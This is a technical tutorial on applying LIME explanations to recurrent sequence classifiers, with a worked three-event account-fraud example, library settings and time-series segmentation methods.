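# LIME for sequence classifiers: finding which input steps drive a recurrent model's prediction

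## What a recurrent classifier computes and what LIME tries to explain

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington introduced it in 2016. LIME randomly alters the input many times, records how the classifier's output changes, and produces a short list of the parts of the input that counted for or against the predicted class.

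A recurrent classifier is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and then assigns the whole sequence to a class. A step is one position in the sequence, such as a word in a sentence, an event in a log, or a reading from a sensor. Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most language work, but recurrent networks are still used where the data are streams of events or measurements and the hardware is limited. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, ran one on a small industrial gateway to detect floods of hostile network traffic. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses another as a baseline for payment fraud, where it reads the current transaction and up to ten earlier events. With such a model, LIME is used to find which steps drove one particular output.

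### From a sequence to a score

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) studied a recurrent classifier that scores bank accounts for takeover, the kind of fraud in which a thief gets into someone else's account and moves money out. The classifier's input is the account's log of logins, transactions and "enrollments", which are changes to the account's settings such as a new password or a new device. Each event is a row of numbers for features such as its type, the amount, the location and the client's age. The classifier gave one log of 286 events a fraud score of 0.84. The last five events were an enrollment, a login and three transactions. Fraud analysts have seen an enrollment followed by a login and then a transaction in many stolen accounts, although honest clients do each of these things all the time.

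A recurrent network can pick up such a succession because it keeps a running summary of what it has read, the hidden state. This is a list of numbers, all zero at the start. At step t the network combines the previous state h_(t-1) with the new event x_t:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

The matrices W and U and the vector b hold the weights the network learned in training, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. (Notation varies, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) writes U for the weights on the old state and W for those on the input.) After the last step, a small calculation turns the final state into a score between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the final state tends to reflect the end of a sequence better than its beginning, so some designs average the states of all steps or add a second network that reads backwards.

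Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates to a recurrent network. Gates are numbers between 0 and 1, recomputed at each step, that set how much old memory the network keeps and how much new content it adds. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues explained in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) that a gated network can keep an early feature over many steps, whereas a simple recurrent network overwrites its state at every step.

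An analyst cannot tell from any of this which events produced the 0.84. Inspecting the weights doesn't help, because the network applies the same W, U and b at every step, so no weight is specific to the enrollment or to the last transaction. One version of the gateway model of Alemayehu and colleagues, a deliberately compact GRU, has 46,815 parameters, but even a model with three would have this problem because it would also reuse them at every step.

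In a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with W = 0.5, U = 1 and b = 0, the sequence 1, 0, 0 gives a final state of 0.18, while 0, 0, 1 gives 0.76, though both contain the same values. Changing the first step from 1 to 0 moves the final state by 0.18 if two zeros follow. If two ones follow, it moves the final state by only about 0.01, because the state is already close to its ceiling, where the tanh curve is nearly flat. Even with the same weights, how much a step matters depends on the rest of the sequence, so it has to be assessed separately for each input sequence.

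### Explaining one prediction from outside

An attribution is a number for each step that measures how much the step contributed to the model's score. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) calls it relevance and defines it as the importance of a word for or against a chosen class. In the account log, an event with a positive attribution pushed the score towards fraud, and an event with a negative one pushed it away.

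*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of methods that includes LIME as post-hoc, model-agnostic and local. LIME is post-hoc because it works on a finished model and leaves that model unchanged. It is model-agnostic because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights or hidden states. It is local because it explains one prediction rather than the classifier's behaviour in general.

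Bento and colleagues worked from outside the model because they needed a method that would serve many clients with different models, sometimes with access only to an interface that returns scores. Alemayehu and colleagues argue that where people need to understand decisions, a compact model they can read directly is better than a later explanation of an opaque one. They pair their GRU with a decision tree of at most five tests and attach the tree's rule to every alert. On two of their three benchmarks, a tree of unrestricted depth was more accurate than the pair, which is a good reason to check whether a task needs a recurrent model at all. But their tree uses only the latest traffic record, while the GRU uses sixteen, so anyone who wants to know what the GRU took from the other fifteen still needs an explainer.

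LIME generates many altered copies of the log under study. In each copy, it switches off a random selection of units and replaces each one with a filler such as an average event. A unit is whatever LIME treats as a whole, here a single event. The classifier scores every copy. LIME then fits a simple, usually linear model, called the surrogate, that predicts the score from which units were on and which were off, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The surrogate's coefficient for an event is that event's attribution. For example, if copies without the enrollment tend to score much lower, the enrollment gets a large positive attribution.

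### What LIME was for, and what its inventors tried it on

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted to help people judge whether to trust a prediction. One of their example classifiers sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about atheism or Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

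An explanation had to work with any model, be interpretable, and be locally faithful. Interpretable meant that a person could understand it, which rules out a list of several hundred weights, as well as features that mean nothing to a reader, such as the coordinates of a word vector. Locally faithful meant that it matched the classifier's behaviour near the input in question, but not necessarily elsewhere. Interpretability and local fidelity conflict because a short list of linear weights cannot reproduce everything a complicated model does, even close to one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the classifier is strongly non-linear near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

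The original LIME experiments included no text classifier that used word order. Four of the five kinds tested took a bag of words as input, which records the words in a document but not their order. The fifth, a random forest of 1,000 trees, took the average of the document's word vectors, which is the same whatever order the words come in. The image examples used Google's Inception network, and the trials with human subjects used bag-of-words or image models. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important features in two classifiers simple enough for the researchers to know which features mattered, but both of those also ignored word order. The researchers left speech and video to future work.

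Using LIME on a recurrent classifier therefore extends the original method. LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), were the first to do this, in the workshop paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They used LIME to explain an LSTM's prediction that the sentence "This is not bad." is positive, and it gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". This single example shows that LIME can run on an LSTM, but not how often its explanations are right.

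More than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, according to Knab and colleagues, who list LSTMs among the models that people explain with LIME. *Explainable AI in Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Solar Storms* (2025) applies LIME's explainer for tables to an LSTM that reads series of measurements, although the columns of a table have no order. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's continued popularity to its speed and its ability to work with any type of model, and notes that repeated runs can give different explanations.

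### What changes when the input is a sequence

Even "not bad" depends on word order. Liu and Zhang (2022), in *ReX*, ran LIME on a similar sentence, "Bob is not a bad boy", this time with a transformer, and again both words came out strongly positive. They object that a reader of this explanation would expect "Bob is a bad boy" to be positive too. According to the LIME paper, both words get their weight in such cases because only the combination makes the sentence positive. That correctly describes what happens when either word is removed, but it doesn't show what "bad" does alone. The weights also don't show that "not" has to come before "bad". Standard LIME can't detect this because it removes or replaces steps but never rearranges them. For the same reason, it can show that the enrollment, the login and the transaction each mattered, but not whether the reverse order would have scored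 just as high.

Sequences also differ in length, whereas every row of a table has the same columns. In a sample of 1,000 account logs that the fraud model had flagged, Bento and colleagues found a median of about 139 events and a maximum of 2,187. The twelfth event in one log doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another, so attributions can't be meaningfully combined across accounts by position, as they can by column in a table. As Liu and Zhang observe, most explainers of this kind also produce only altered inputs of the original length, though some explainers for text delete words. Deleting an event moves all later events closer to the earlier ones, while filling the gap preserves the spacing but adds an event that never happened. For a log of 139 events, LIME can try only a few thousand of the 2^139 ways to choose which events to keep.

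Neighbouring steps are also often correlated. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan process in which staff receive an application, check the documents and then validate it. If the middle event is removed, the classifier receives a loan that someone validated without checking. It may never have seen such a case in training, and its score for an off-distribution input, one unlike its training data, may mean little. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes the same problem with sensor readings and prices, where adding random noise to single points destroys the dependence between each value and the next. That review also raises the question of whether "local" should mean the moments just before and after or other periods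 with a similar past. According to *L2GTX* (2026), many adaptations of LIME treat time steps as independent features. Correlation can also hide influence. If two adjacent readings carry the same information, removing either one changes little, so both may look unimportant even when the classifier depends heavily on what they share.

Finally, changing the third event in a recurrent network's input changes the third hidden state and, through it, every later state. The attribution of an early event therefore includes its effect through later steps. How long this effect lasts depends on the architecture. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues explained in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) that the final state of a simple recurrent network retains little information about the first inputs, whereas an LSTM whose forget gates stay close to one can treat the first and last words alike. Low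 attributions for early steps in a simple network may accurately reflect its short memory.

An explainer that alters only the current event and freezes the hidden state misses the influence of earlier events. Bento and colleagues analyzed the log with the score of 0.84 using their method, TimeSHAP, which alters events anywhere in the sequence and divides up the score by a rule from game theory. The enrollment received 0.48 and the transaction just before the last received 0.24. The last transaction, which the model was scoring, received only 0.001 because the events before it were already enough to mark the account as stolen. Across the flagged logs, the current event supplied 41% of the score on average, and the history supplied the rest. Treating the whole hidden state as one extra feature would account for that history, but with a single number for 285 events. To separate their contributions,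 LIME has to switch off events throughout the log and run the network again on each altered copy.

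## The LIME procedure, worked through on a three-step sequence

With a very short log, one can write down everything the classifier does and check LIME's explanation against it. Take an invented log of three events, an enrollment, a login and a transaction, with a fraud score of 0.80. Let z1, z2 and z3 stand for the three events, each equal to 1 if LIME keeps the event and 0 if LIME switches it off. Suppose the classifier's score for any copy of the log is

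f = 0.1 + 0.5·z1·z3 + 0.2·z2

The login adds 0.2 to the score regardless of what else is in the log. The enrollment and the transaction add 0.5 only when both are present. No real recurrent network contains such a formula, but this doesn't affect the procedure because LIME uses only the scores.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues defined an explanation as the solution to a minimization problem:

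ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input sequence and f is the classifier, or more exactly the probability it assigns to one class. If there are several classes, LIME explains each of them separately. G is the family of surrogates to choose from, such as all linear models or all small decision trees, and g is one member of that family. The surrogate's only input is a mask z, the list of ones and zeros that records which units a copy keeps. The term π_x(z) is the weight of that copy, which is larger the closer the copy is to x. L measures how badly g reproduces f on the copies:

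L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is short for the classifier's score on the copy that mask z produces. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate with the smallest total.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for a linear model with at most K non-zero weights and to infinity for any other. The user chooses K, and LIME looks for the best fit within that limit. They used K = 10 in their simulated experiments and K = 6 when people had to pick the better of two classifiers.

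### Masks, copies and scores

LIME treats the three events as units and samples random masks over them. For a document with m distinct words, the standard software first picks how many words to remove, with every number from 1 to m equally likely, and then picks that many words at random (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*).

Under the uniform draw, 5,000 masks for a 139-event log include about 36 that remove a single event, and about as many for every other number. Tossing a coin for each event would be simpler, but nearly every copy would then lack about 70 events. Even with the uniform draw, most of the 139 events are never removed alone, so LIME has to infer their separate effects from copies that lack other events too.

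LIME then makes a copy of the sequence for each mask, replacing the units marked 0. The choice of replacement affects the result. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) showed in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that, for a small attention-based classifier, a word's coefficient is near zero whenever the placeholder contributes about as much to the score as the word it replaces.

LIME needs the class probability for each copy, because a label alone would not show changes too small to flip the decision. The copies must also go through the same preprocessing as ordinary inputs. The tutorial *LIME of words* (2017) handles this by combining the tokenizer, the padding step and a bidirectional LSTM into one function that takes raw text and returns probabilities. Scoring 5,000 copies of a film review that way took 20 seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds for 5,000 copies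 with a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the training set.

### Weighting the copies

For text, the weight of a copy is

π(z) = exp(−d(**1**, z)² / 2ν²)

where **1** is the mask that keeps everything, d is the cosine distance between the two masks, and ν is the kernel width. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a mask removes s of m units, the distance works out as 1 − √(1 − s/m), so the weight depends only on the fraction removed. At the default of ν = 0.25, a copy that lacks half its units has a weight of 0.50, and a copy that lacks nine-tenths has a weight of 0.02.

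Knab and colleagues give the kernel with Euclidean distance instead, which for masks is the square root of the number of units removed. Removing half of a long log then puts the copy much further from the original than removing half of a short one, so the same kernel width weights the two copies differently. Cosine distance avoids this, which helps when sequences vary in length as much as account logs do.

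Kernel widths have to be converted between papers and code. The software multiplies cosine distances by 100, so its default width of 25 is the same as ν = 0.25. The original paper also has σ² in the kernel where the formula above has 2ν². This difference comes from a square root in the code, visible in *Source code for lime_timeseries* from DIANNA, a library that builds on LIME. A width taken from the paper's formula therefore has to be divided by √2, in addition to the adjustment for the factor of 100, before it goes into the software.

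In the three-event log, removing zero, one, two and three events gives distances of 0, 0.184, 0.423 and 1. The table lists all eight masks with their scores and weights. Its last column shows the surrogate's scores from the fit described below.

| Mask (z1 z2 z3) | Events kept | Classifier's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | all three | 0.80 | 1 | 0.760 |
| 1 1 0 | enrollment, login | 0.30 | 0.764 | 0.375 |
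| 1 0 1 | enrollment, transaction | 0.60 | 0.764 | 0.556 |
| 0 1 1 | login, transaction | 0.30 | 0.764 | 0.375 |
| 1 0 0 | enrollment | 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.171 |
| 0 1 0 | login | 0.30 | 0.240 | −0.010 |
| 0 0 1 | transaction | 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.171 |
| 0 0 0 | none | 0.10 | 0.0003 | −0.214 |

### Selecting units and fitting the surrogate

An explanation of a three-event sequence can include every event, but one for a log of 139 events needs to be shortened. Checking every possible set of ten events would mean fitting more than 500 trillion models, so Ribeiro and colleagues used a shortcut they called K-LASSO. The Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Under a heavy penalty, all coefficients are zero, and as the penalty is reduced, events enter the model a few at a time. K-LASSO reduces the penalty until K events are in the model. It then discards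 the Lasso's coefficients, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new ones for those K events by least squares.

According to its documentation, the original LIME package uses K-LASSO only if the user selects the option "lasso_path". By default, it adds units to the model one by one when K is 6 or less. For larger K, it fits all the units at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The default K is 10, so most users get the second method.

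The last fit is a weighted ridge regression, which finds the coefficients β that minimize

Σ π_i · (y_i − β·z_i)² + λ‖β‖²

where y_i is the classifier's score for copy i, and each z_i carries an extra 1 at the front so that β includes an intercept. The second term keeps the coefficients small. Mardaoui and Garreau pointed out that the software's setting of λ = 1 hardly matters, because the first term grows with the number of copies and 5,000 of them swamp the penalty. With only eight copies it would matter a good deal, so the example uses λ = 0. The solution is then (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy, where Z holds the masks as rows, W holds the weights on its diagonal, and y holds the scores.

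In words, the best fit is the one whose weighted errors cancel out, both over all the masks and over the masks that keep any given event. The enrollment and the transaction play identical roles in f, so they share a coefficient a. With c for the login and b for the intercept, the weighted sums from the table give three equations:

4.010b + 5.534a + 2.767c = 1.836

5.534b + 9.062a + 3.528c = 3.023

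2.767b + 3.528a + 2.767c = 1.330

The first equation covers all eight masks, the second adds the conditions for the enrollment and the transaction, and the third covers the login. The solution is a = 0.385, c = 0.204 and b = −0.214.

The attributions are therefore 0.385 for the enrollment, 0.204 for the login and 0.385 for the transaction. The software also returns the intercept and the surrogate's score for the original input, which is 0.76 here, compared with the classifier's 0.80. Finally, it returns the weighted R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.84 in this example.

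### What the coefficients mean

The login's coefficient is nearly right. Removing the login always costs 0.2, and the surrogate puts the cost at 0.204.

The enrollment's coefficient of 0.385 is best read as a weighted average of its effect over copies similar to this log. Removing the enrollment lowers the model's output by 0.5 if the transaction is present and has no effect if the transaction is absent. The coefficient falls between these two values, closer to 0.5 because masks that keep the transaction carry 69% of the total weight.

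Because of this blend, adding coefficients together can be misleading. The surrogate predicts that removing both the enrollment and the transaction will lower the score by 0.77, but the actual drop is 0.5, the same as for removing either one alone. All three coefficients add up to 0.97, but the full log scores only 0.7 higher than the empty one. The negative intercept also has no meaning in the classifier. It is the surrogate's score for an empty log, and it can be an impossible probability because the empty log's weight is only 0.0003, so an error there barely affects the fit.

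As with the words in "not bad", the attributions don't show that the enrollment and the transaction work only as a pair. A classifier that simply added 0.385, 0.204 and 0.385 to a base score of 0.02, with no pairing, would get the same three attributions. To tell the two classifiers apart, an analyst has to look at the individual scores. In the table, the log scores 0.10 whether it contains only the enrollment or nothing, so the enrollment has no effect without the transaction.

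Shortening the explanation also changes the coefficients. With K = 2, any of the selection methods would keep the enrollment and the transaction, and the second fit would lower both coefficients from 0.385 to 0.343. Because an attribution depends on which units are in the model, explanations of different lengths are not directly comparable.

Using each mask once is a simplification. On three units, the standard sampler would produce the empty log a third of the time and each of the six partial logs a ninth of the time, while the intact log would appear once in 5,000 copies. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, the coefficients would then settle at about 0.29, 0.11 and 0.29, and the login would get little more than half its true effect. This happens because most of the weight now falls on copies with exactly one event missing, where keeping the login means losing one of the pair. The spillover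 is smaller in longer sequences, which have more units.

### The standard text explainer and repeated words

Most people who explain a text classifier with LIME use the package's LimeTextExplainer. By default it makes 5,000 copies, uses cosine distance with a width of 25, and returns ten words. It explains the class with index 1 unless the user asks for another. In *LIME of words*, that class was "positive", and the LSTM gave the review only an 11% probability of being positive. Words with negative attributions in that explanation therefore supported the LSTM's actual prediction.

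The "bow" (bag of words) setting, which is on by default, also causes problems with recurrent models because it makes the explainer treat all occurrences of a word as a single unit. If "good" appears ten times, a mask either keeps all ten or deletes all ten. That suits a classifier that only counts words, but a recurrent classifier may respond strongly to one occurrence and not to the next.

The film review in *LIME of words* uses "tied" in two different ways. The reviewer writes that by the end "the story line was tied up", which is mild, and then that the filmmaker "should be tied up, too", which is an insult. The default setting, which was used here, gives both occurrences a single coefficient and so hides this difference.

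Deleting words also moves the remaining words closer together. Later in the review, the writer hopes that the filmmaker "never attempts to write/direct another film". A mask that removes "attempts" and "to" leaves "never write", so the LSTM reads two words consecutively that were originally three steps apart. The tutorial's LSTM also reads only the last 80 words of a review, so in a longer review, each deletion within those 80 would pull in an earlier word that had no part in the original prediction.

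By default, the LIME package deletes words from a text but keeps the remaining words in order, so an LSTM can score the altered copies. For a short text without repeated words, this may do little harm. But it can't give separate attributions to two occurrences of a word, and it changes the distances between words, which a recurrent classifier may depend on. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, sampled short runs of consecutive words instead. They concluded that LIME's bag-of-words sampling can't be used for recurrent networks at all, because these networks respect word order, but that conclusion is too strong for the current package.

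Setting bow=False solves both problems. It treats each word position as a separate unit and replaces a removed word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ", so the other words stay in place. The package's documentation recommends this setting for classifiers that use word order, which include all recurrent ones. Because there are more units, the explainer needs more copies for a steady result. The placeholder can also be lost before it reaches the classifier. The Keras tokenizer, which *LIME of words* used, drops words outside its vocabulary unless the user defines a token for them. "UNKWORDZ" then never reaches the LSTM, and the words on either side become adjacent. The "mask_string" option lets the user choose a placeholder in the classifier's vocabulary.

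"Write" received a large negative weight in that review, and the tutorial's explanation is that "he never attempts to" comes before it. That is plausible, but even with the setting, a coefficient for "write" could not confirm it, just as 0.385 does not show the link between the enrollment and the transaction. A direct check needs only four copies of the review: one intact, one without "never", one without "write", and one without either. If removing "write" changes the score only when "never" is present, the explanation is right.

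Other libraries' versions of LIME use different settings. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* calls the same explainer with the same width and number of copies but sets bow=False by default, and ferret, a library for comparing explanations of text models, also turns the setting off. ELI5 has its own version of LIME, with a "position_dependent" option that is off by default. It also uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight unless the user sets a width. In the three-event example, this would raise the weight of a copy with two events missing from 0.240 to 0.577. Judging someone else's LIME explanation of a recurrent model therefore requires knowing which library and settings produced it.

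LimeTextExplainer accepts only strings, so it can't take event logs or sensor readings directly. The package also includes RecurrentTabularExplainer, for networks that read tables of numbers over time, but it treats every feature at every step as a separate column. A log of 139 events with ten features each would have 1,390 columns and no single attribution for an event. Users who want one number per event can write the masking step themselves and pass the masks, scores and distances to LimeBase, the package's fitting routine, with the intact sequence in the first row. DIANNA does this for time series, but by default it makes only one altered copy, so users need to raise that number to get a meaningful result.

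## Choosing the units: words, events, time segments and channels

Anyone who writes the masking step has to decide what each entry of the mask switches off. In the three-event log, a linear surrogate cannot reproduce the classifier's score exactly if each event has its own entry. It can if a single entry u switches the enrollment and the transaction on and off together, because the score is then 0.1 + 0.5·u + 0.2·z2, with a weight of 0.5 for the pair and 0.2 for the login. However, the analyst has to suspect beforehand that the paired events act together, and the result no longer shows that both are necessary.

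### Why single readings make poor units

A word or an account event usually means something by itself, but a single sensor reading seldom does. *LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) listed the choice of a meaningful unit as the first of three open questions in adapting LIME to time series.

Suppose a classifier responds to a wave that spans 20 of the 96 readings in a heart recording. If the response depends on the wave's average height, a wave that accounts for 0.6 of the score contributes only 0.03 per reading, which is easily lost among other effects. If any one of the 20 readings is enough for the classifier to detect the wave, the effect appears only in copies that lack all 20. The sampler in LIME's text explainer would produce such a copy about one time in twenty, but these copies lack 95% of the recording on average, and the default kernel gives a typical one a weight below 0.01. If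 the whole wave is treated as a single unit, about half of all copies lack it.

The number of units grows quickly when there are several channels. In *Improving Accuracy and Explainability of Online Handwriting Recognition*, Azimi, Chang and colleagues (2022) explained an LSTM that recognizes letters from pen movements. The pen's sensors record 13 channels for about 48 steps on average, which makes some 630 readings per recording. They cut each channel into 20 slices, which gave LIME 260 units, and displayed the 30 most important. The table shows how many units other choices would have given for the same recording.

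| Unit | Number of units | What the attribution can locate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of one channel | about 630 | moment and channel |
| One slice of one channel | 260 | period and channel |
| One slice of one sensor, all axes together | 100 | period and sensor |
| One step, all channels together | about 48 | moment |
| One slice, all channels together | 20 | period |
| One channel, whole recording | 13 | channel |
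| One sensor, whole recording | 5 | sensor |

Even the 260 units are very small, since each slice covers only two or three steps. For a letter "B", the influence came mainly from the 6th, 8th and 12th channels, which could have been tested directly with 13 units, one per channel. The pen has two accelerometers, a gyroscope and a magnetometer with three axes each, plus a force sensor. Grouping the axes of each sensor also makes physical sense, because a copy that replaces one axis of an accelerometer and keeps the other two may describe a movement that no hand could make.

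### Words and events

LIME splits text at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores, so it breaks "isn't" into "isn" and "t", and a mask can remove half of a negation. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, a whole clause becomes one unit. The split_expression setting accepts another pattern or a function that returns a list of tokens, so users can supply the classifier's own tokenizer or keep a phrase such as "not bad" together. The char_level option, which requires bow=False, makes every character a unit and is useful mainly for classifiers that read characters.

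For event logs, Bento and colleagues compute attributions for events, for features over the whole log, and for cells, where a cell is one feature of one event. A log of 139 events with ten features each therefore has 139, 10 or 1,390 units. Their method, TimeSHAP, first finds the important events and features, then computes attributions for the cells where they meet and groups the other cells together, so it doesn't have to fit all 1,390 at once.

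It also merges old events of little importance into a single unit, which reduced computing time and the variance of the attributions. The same grouping works with LIME, because a mask entry can stand for any set of steps. The analyst should first check that switching off the whole block of old events hardly changes the score, since merging them would otherwise hide an important early event, such as a password change that began a theft.

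### Ready-made explainers for series

LIME's RecurrentTabularExplainer gives every feature at every step its own column, with no grouping. Every input must have the same number of steps, so shorter logs need padding. With ten features per event, padding to the length of the longest flagged account log would give every log 21,870 columns.

The explainer also makes its copies differently from the methods described so far. By default it divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, then draws a new value for every column from the training distribution, independently of the neighbouring columns. A copy falls into the same bin as the original in only about a quarter of the columns, scattered at random, so the values at consecutive steps no longer fit together. LIME's ordinary table explainer can draw continuous values around the input being explained, but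 the recurrent version has no such option.

Its kernel doesn't restore the locality, because nearly every copy gets about the same weight. With n columns, a typical copy differs from the original in 0.75n of them, so the squared Euclidean distance is 0.75n. The default kernel width is 0.75√n, so the copy's weight is exp(−0.75n / (2 · 0.5625n)), or 0.51, whatever the length of the series. The coefficients are also hard to read as the importance of events. A coefficient for step 137 measures whether it mattered that the amount fell in a particular quarter of the training values, not whether event 137 mattered. This may be acceptable for a short input in which every column has a fixed meaning, but it is a poor default for long logs.

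DIANNA's explainer for time series also works on individual readings. It has a setting called num_slices, but the function never uses it. Several other settings need changing before the explainer gives any result:

- With the number of samples, num_samples, left at 1, the only copy is the intact series, so the surrogate has nothing to learn from.
- The number of features, num_features, is also 1. It has to equal the number of steps times the number of channels, because the function rearranges the coefficients into the shape of the series at the end and fails if some are missing.
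- The code fixes the share of readings to keep at a tenth, and changing this means editing the source.

DIANNA then fits the surrogate to the masked readings instead of to the ones and zeros of the mask. Each coefficient therefore measures the change in score per unit of measurement, so it changes if a pressure is recorded in pascals instead of kilopascals. Multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the original reading and its replacement gives a number closer to an ordinary attribution. For anyone who wants segments, building the masks by hand and passing them to LimeBase is simpler.

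### Ways to cut a series into segments

The simplest method divides the series into segments of equal length. However, a boundary can split a pattern, or one segment can contain two patterns with opposite effects.

*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) extended LIME to forecasting models and added several other ways to place the segment boundaries. One uses windows that grow exponentially. In a series of 72 steps, the first four windows are about 1, 2, 7 and 20 steps long, and the last covers the remaining 42. This longest window covers the most recent steps, where an explanation of a recurrent network is likely to need the most detail, so reversing the order of the windows would suit such a network better.

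Two more methods use the matrix profile. For every stretch of a chosen length m, the matrix profile gives the distance to the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. This distance is low for repeated patterns and high for unusual ones. The "slopes" method puts boundaries at the k places where the profile changes most steeply. The "bins" method divides the profile's range into k bands and joins neighbouring points that fall in the same band. Because the stretches overlap, a point can belong to two bands. The bins-min variant assigns it to the lower band, and bins-max assigns it to the higher one.

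Another method uses SAX, which turns a series into letters by dividing the range of values into bands. Each run of the same letter becomes a segment. For example, readings that are low, low, high, high, high, low give three segments. The algorithm starts with three bands and adds more until the number of segments is within 10% of the number the user asked for. A noisy signal that hovers around the edge of a band will produce many tiny segments, so Schlegel and colleagues suggest adding a minimum segment length.

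Schlegel and colleagues tested the methods on several models, including an LSTM. Their score compares how much altering highly rated points worsens the forecast with how much altering random points does, so a score below 1 is worse than chance. For the LSTM that forecast road traffic from 72 steps, slopes scored 9.29, bins-min 7.38, SAX 7.34, bins-max 2.68 and exponential windows 0.62. Equal windows worked well on air-quality series of 24 steps. They call these results preliminary, and the models were forecasters rather than classifiers, but this is one of the few comparisons of segmentations that include a recurrent network.

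LIMESegment, the method of Sivill and Flach, places boundaries with an algorithm named NNSegment, which Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*. The algorithm cuts the series into short windows and finds each window's nearest neighbour, the window most like it. If two adjacent windows have different nearest neighbours, it marks a boundary at the beginning or end of the window. The idea is that every reading belongs either to a repeating pattern or to an anomaly, and a change of neighbour suggests a switch from one to the other. With several channels, NNSegment treats each separately, so the boundaries may not line up across channels.

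All of these methods use only the input, so they would draw the same boundaries for any classifier. They may split the signal at a change that doesn't affect the prediction, or leave a uniform-looking stretch whole when the model relies on only part of it. *TimeSeg* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to choose the segments that together carry the most information about the model's prediction. It also notes that there is still little consensus on what makes a segment interpretable.

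### Rises, falls, peaks and troughs as units

A segment's attribution shows where the influence lies but not what shape the signal had there. *Interpreting Black-Box Time Series Classifiers using Parameterised Event Primitives* (Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio, 2024) proposed units that describe the shape. The approach later became LOMATCE, a LIME-like explainer for time series.

LOMATCE first makes altered copies of the input by replacing random segments with zeros or a mean. It then lists the events in each copy, recording the start time, duration and average gradient of each rise or fall, and the time and value of each peak or trough. A clustering algorithm groups similar events within each of these four types, so one cluster might hold steep rises near step 30. The surrogate's inputs are the number of events from each cluster in each copy, and its coefficients show how the score changes with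 those numbers.

LIME therefore no longer explains the same units it switches off. As a side effect, replacing a segment with zeros can create a sudden fall at one end and a rise at the other, and the clusters will include these artificial events along with the real ones. The choice of replacement mattered when Mekonnen and colleagues explained a convolutional network. The surrogate's fidelity score averaged 0.76 on heartbeats and 0.64 on hand movements with zeros, but only 0.67 and 0.44 with means.

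*L2GTX* builds on LOMATCE to describe whole classes. It merges similar clusters from many explained series and summarizes each merged cluster by its typical time, duration or height. One of its two test models was an LSTM-FCN, which runs an LSTM alongside a convolutional network. The surrogates' average R² for that model ranged from about 0.50 on a synthetic dataset, where they left about half the variation unexplained, to 0.83 on heartbeats.

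These averages barely changed as the clusters were merged more heavily. The *L2GTX* paper presents this as a sign that merging keeps the explanation faithful, but it is weak evidence because the R² measures the separate explanations made before merging. Merging can alter the average only by changing which series the method selects. The clustering is also slow for long series, and so far the method handles only one channel. Event units are most useful when the series are short and the reader thinks in shapes, as a cardiologist does.

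### How much the method matters, and how much the number

Papadeas and colleagues compared eight segmentation methods, including equal lengths and NNSegment, on five datasets. The series ranged in length from 150 readings for hand movements to 4,767 for star-brightness curves. For most pairs of dataset and classifier, the choice of method made almost no difference to the quality of the explanation. Equal segments were usually as good as the others or better, and they take almost no computation. Another method, ClaSP, found only one segment until the researchers changed its default period length.

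The main exception was a convolutional network that classified the star curves. Three methods produced a mixture of very long and very short segments there. They did worse than the others when the test replaced readings with random noise and better when it replaced them with the overall mean, so the best segmentation depended on the test.

Papadeas and colleagues also concluded that the number of segments matters more than the method. This conclusion has less support than the one about equal lengths, because they broke down their results by method, replacement and test, but not by number of segments.

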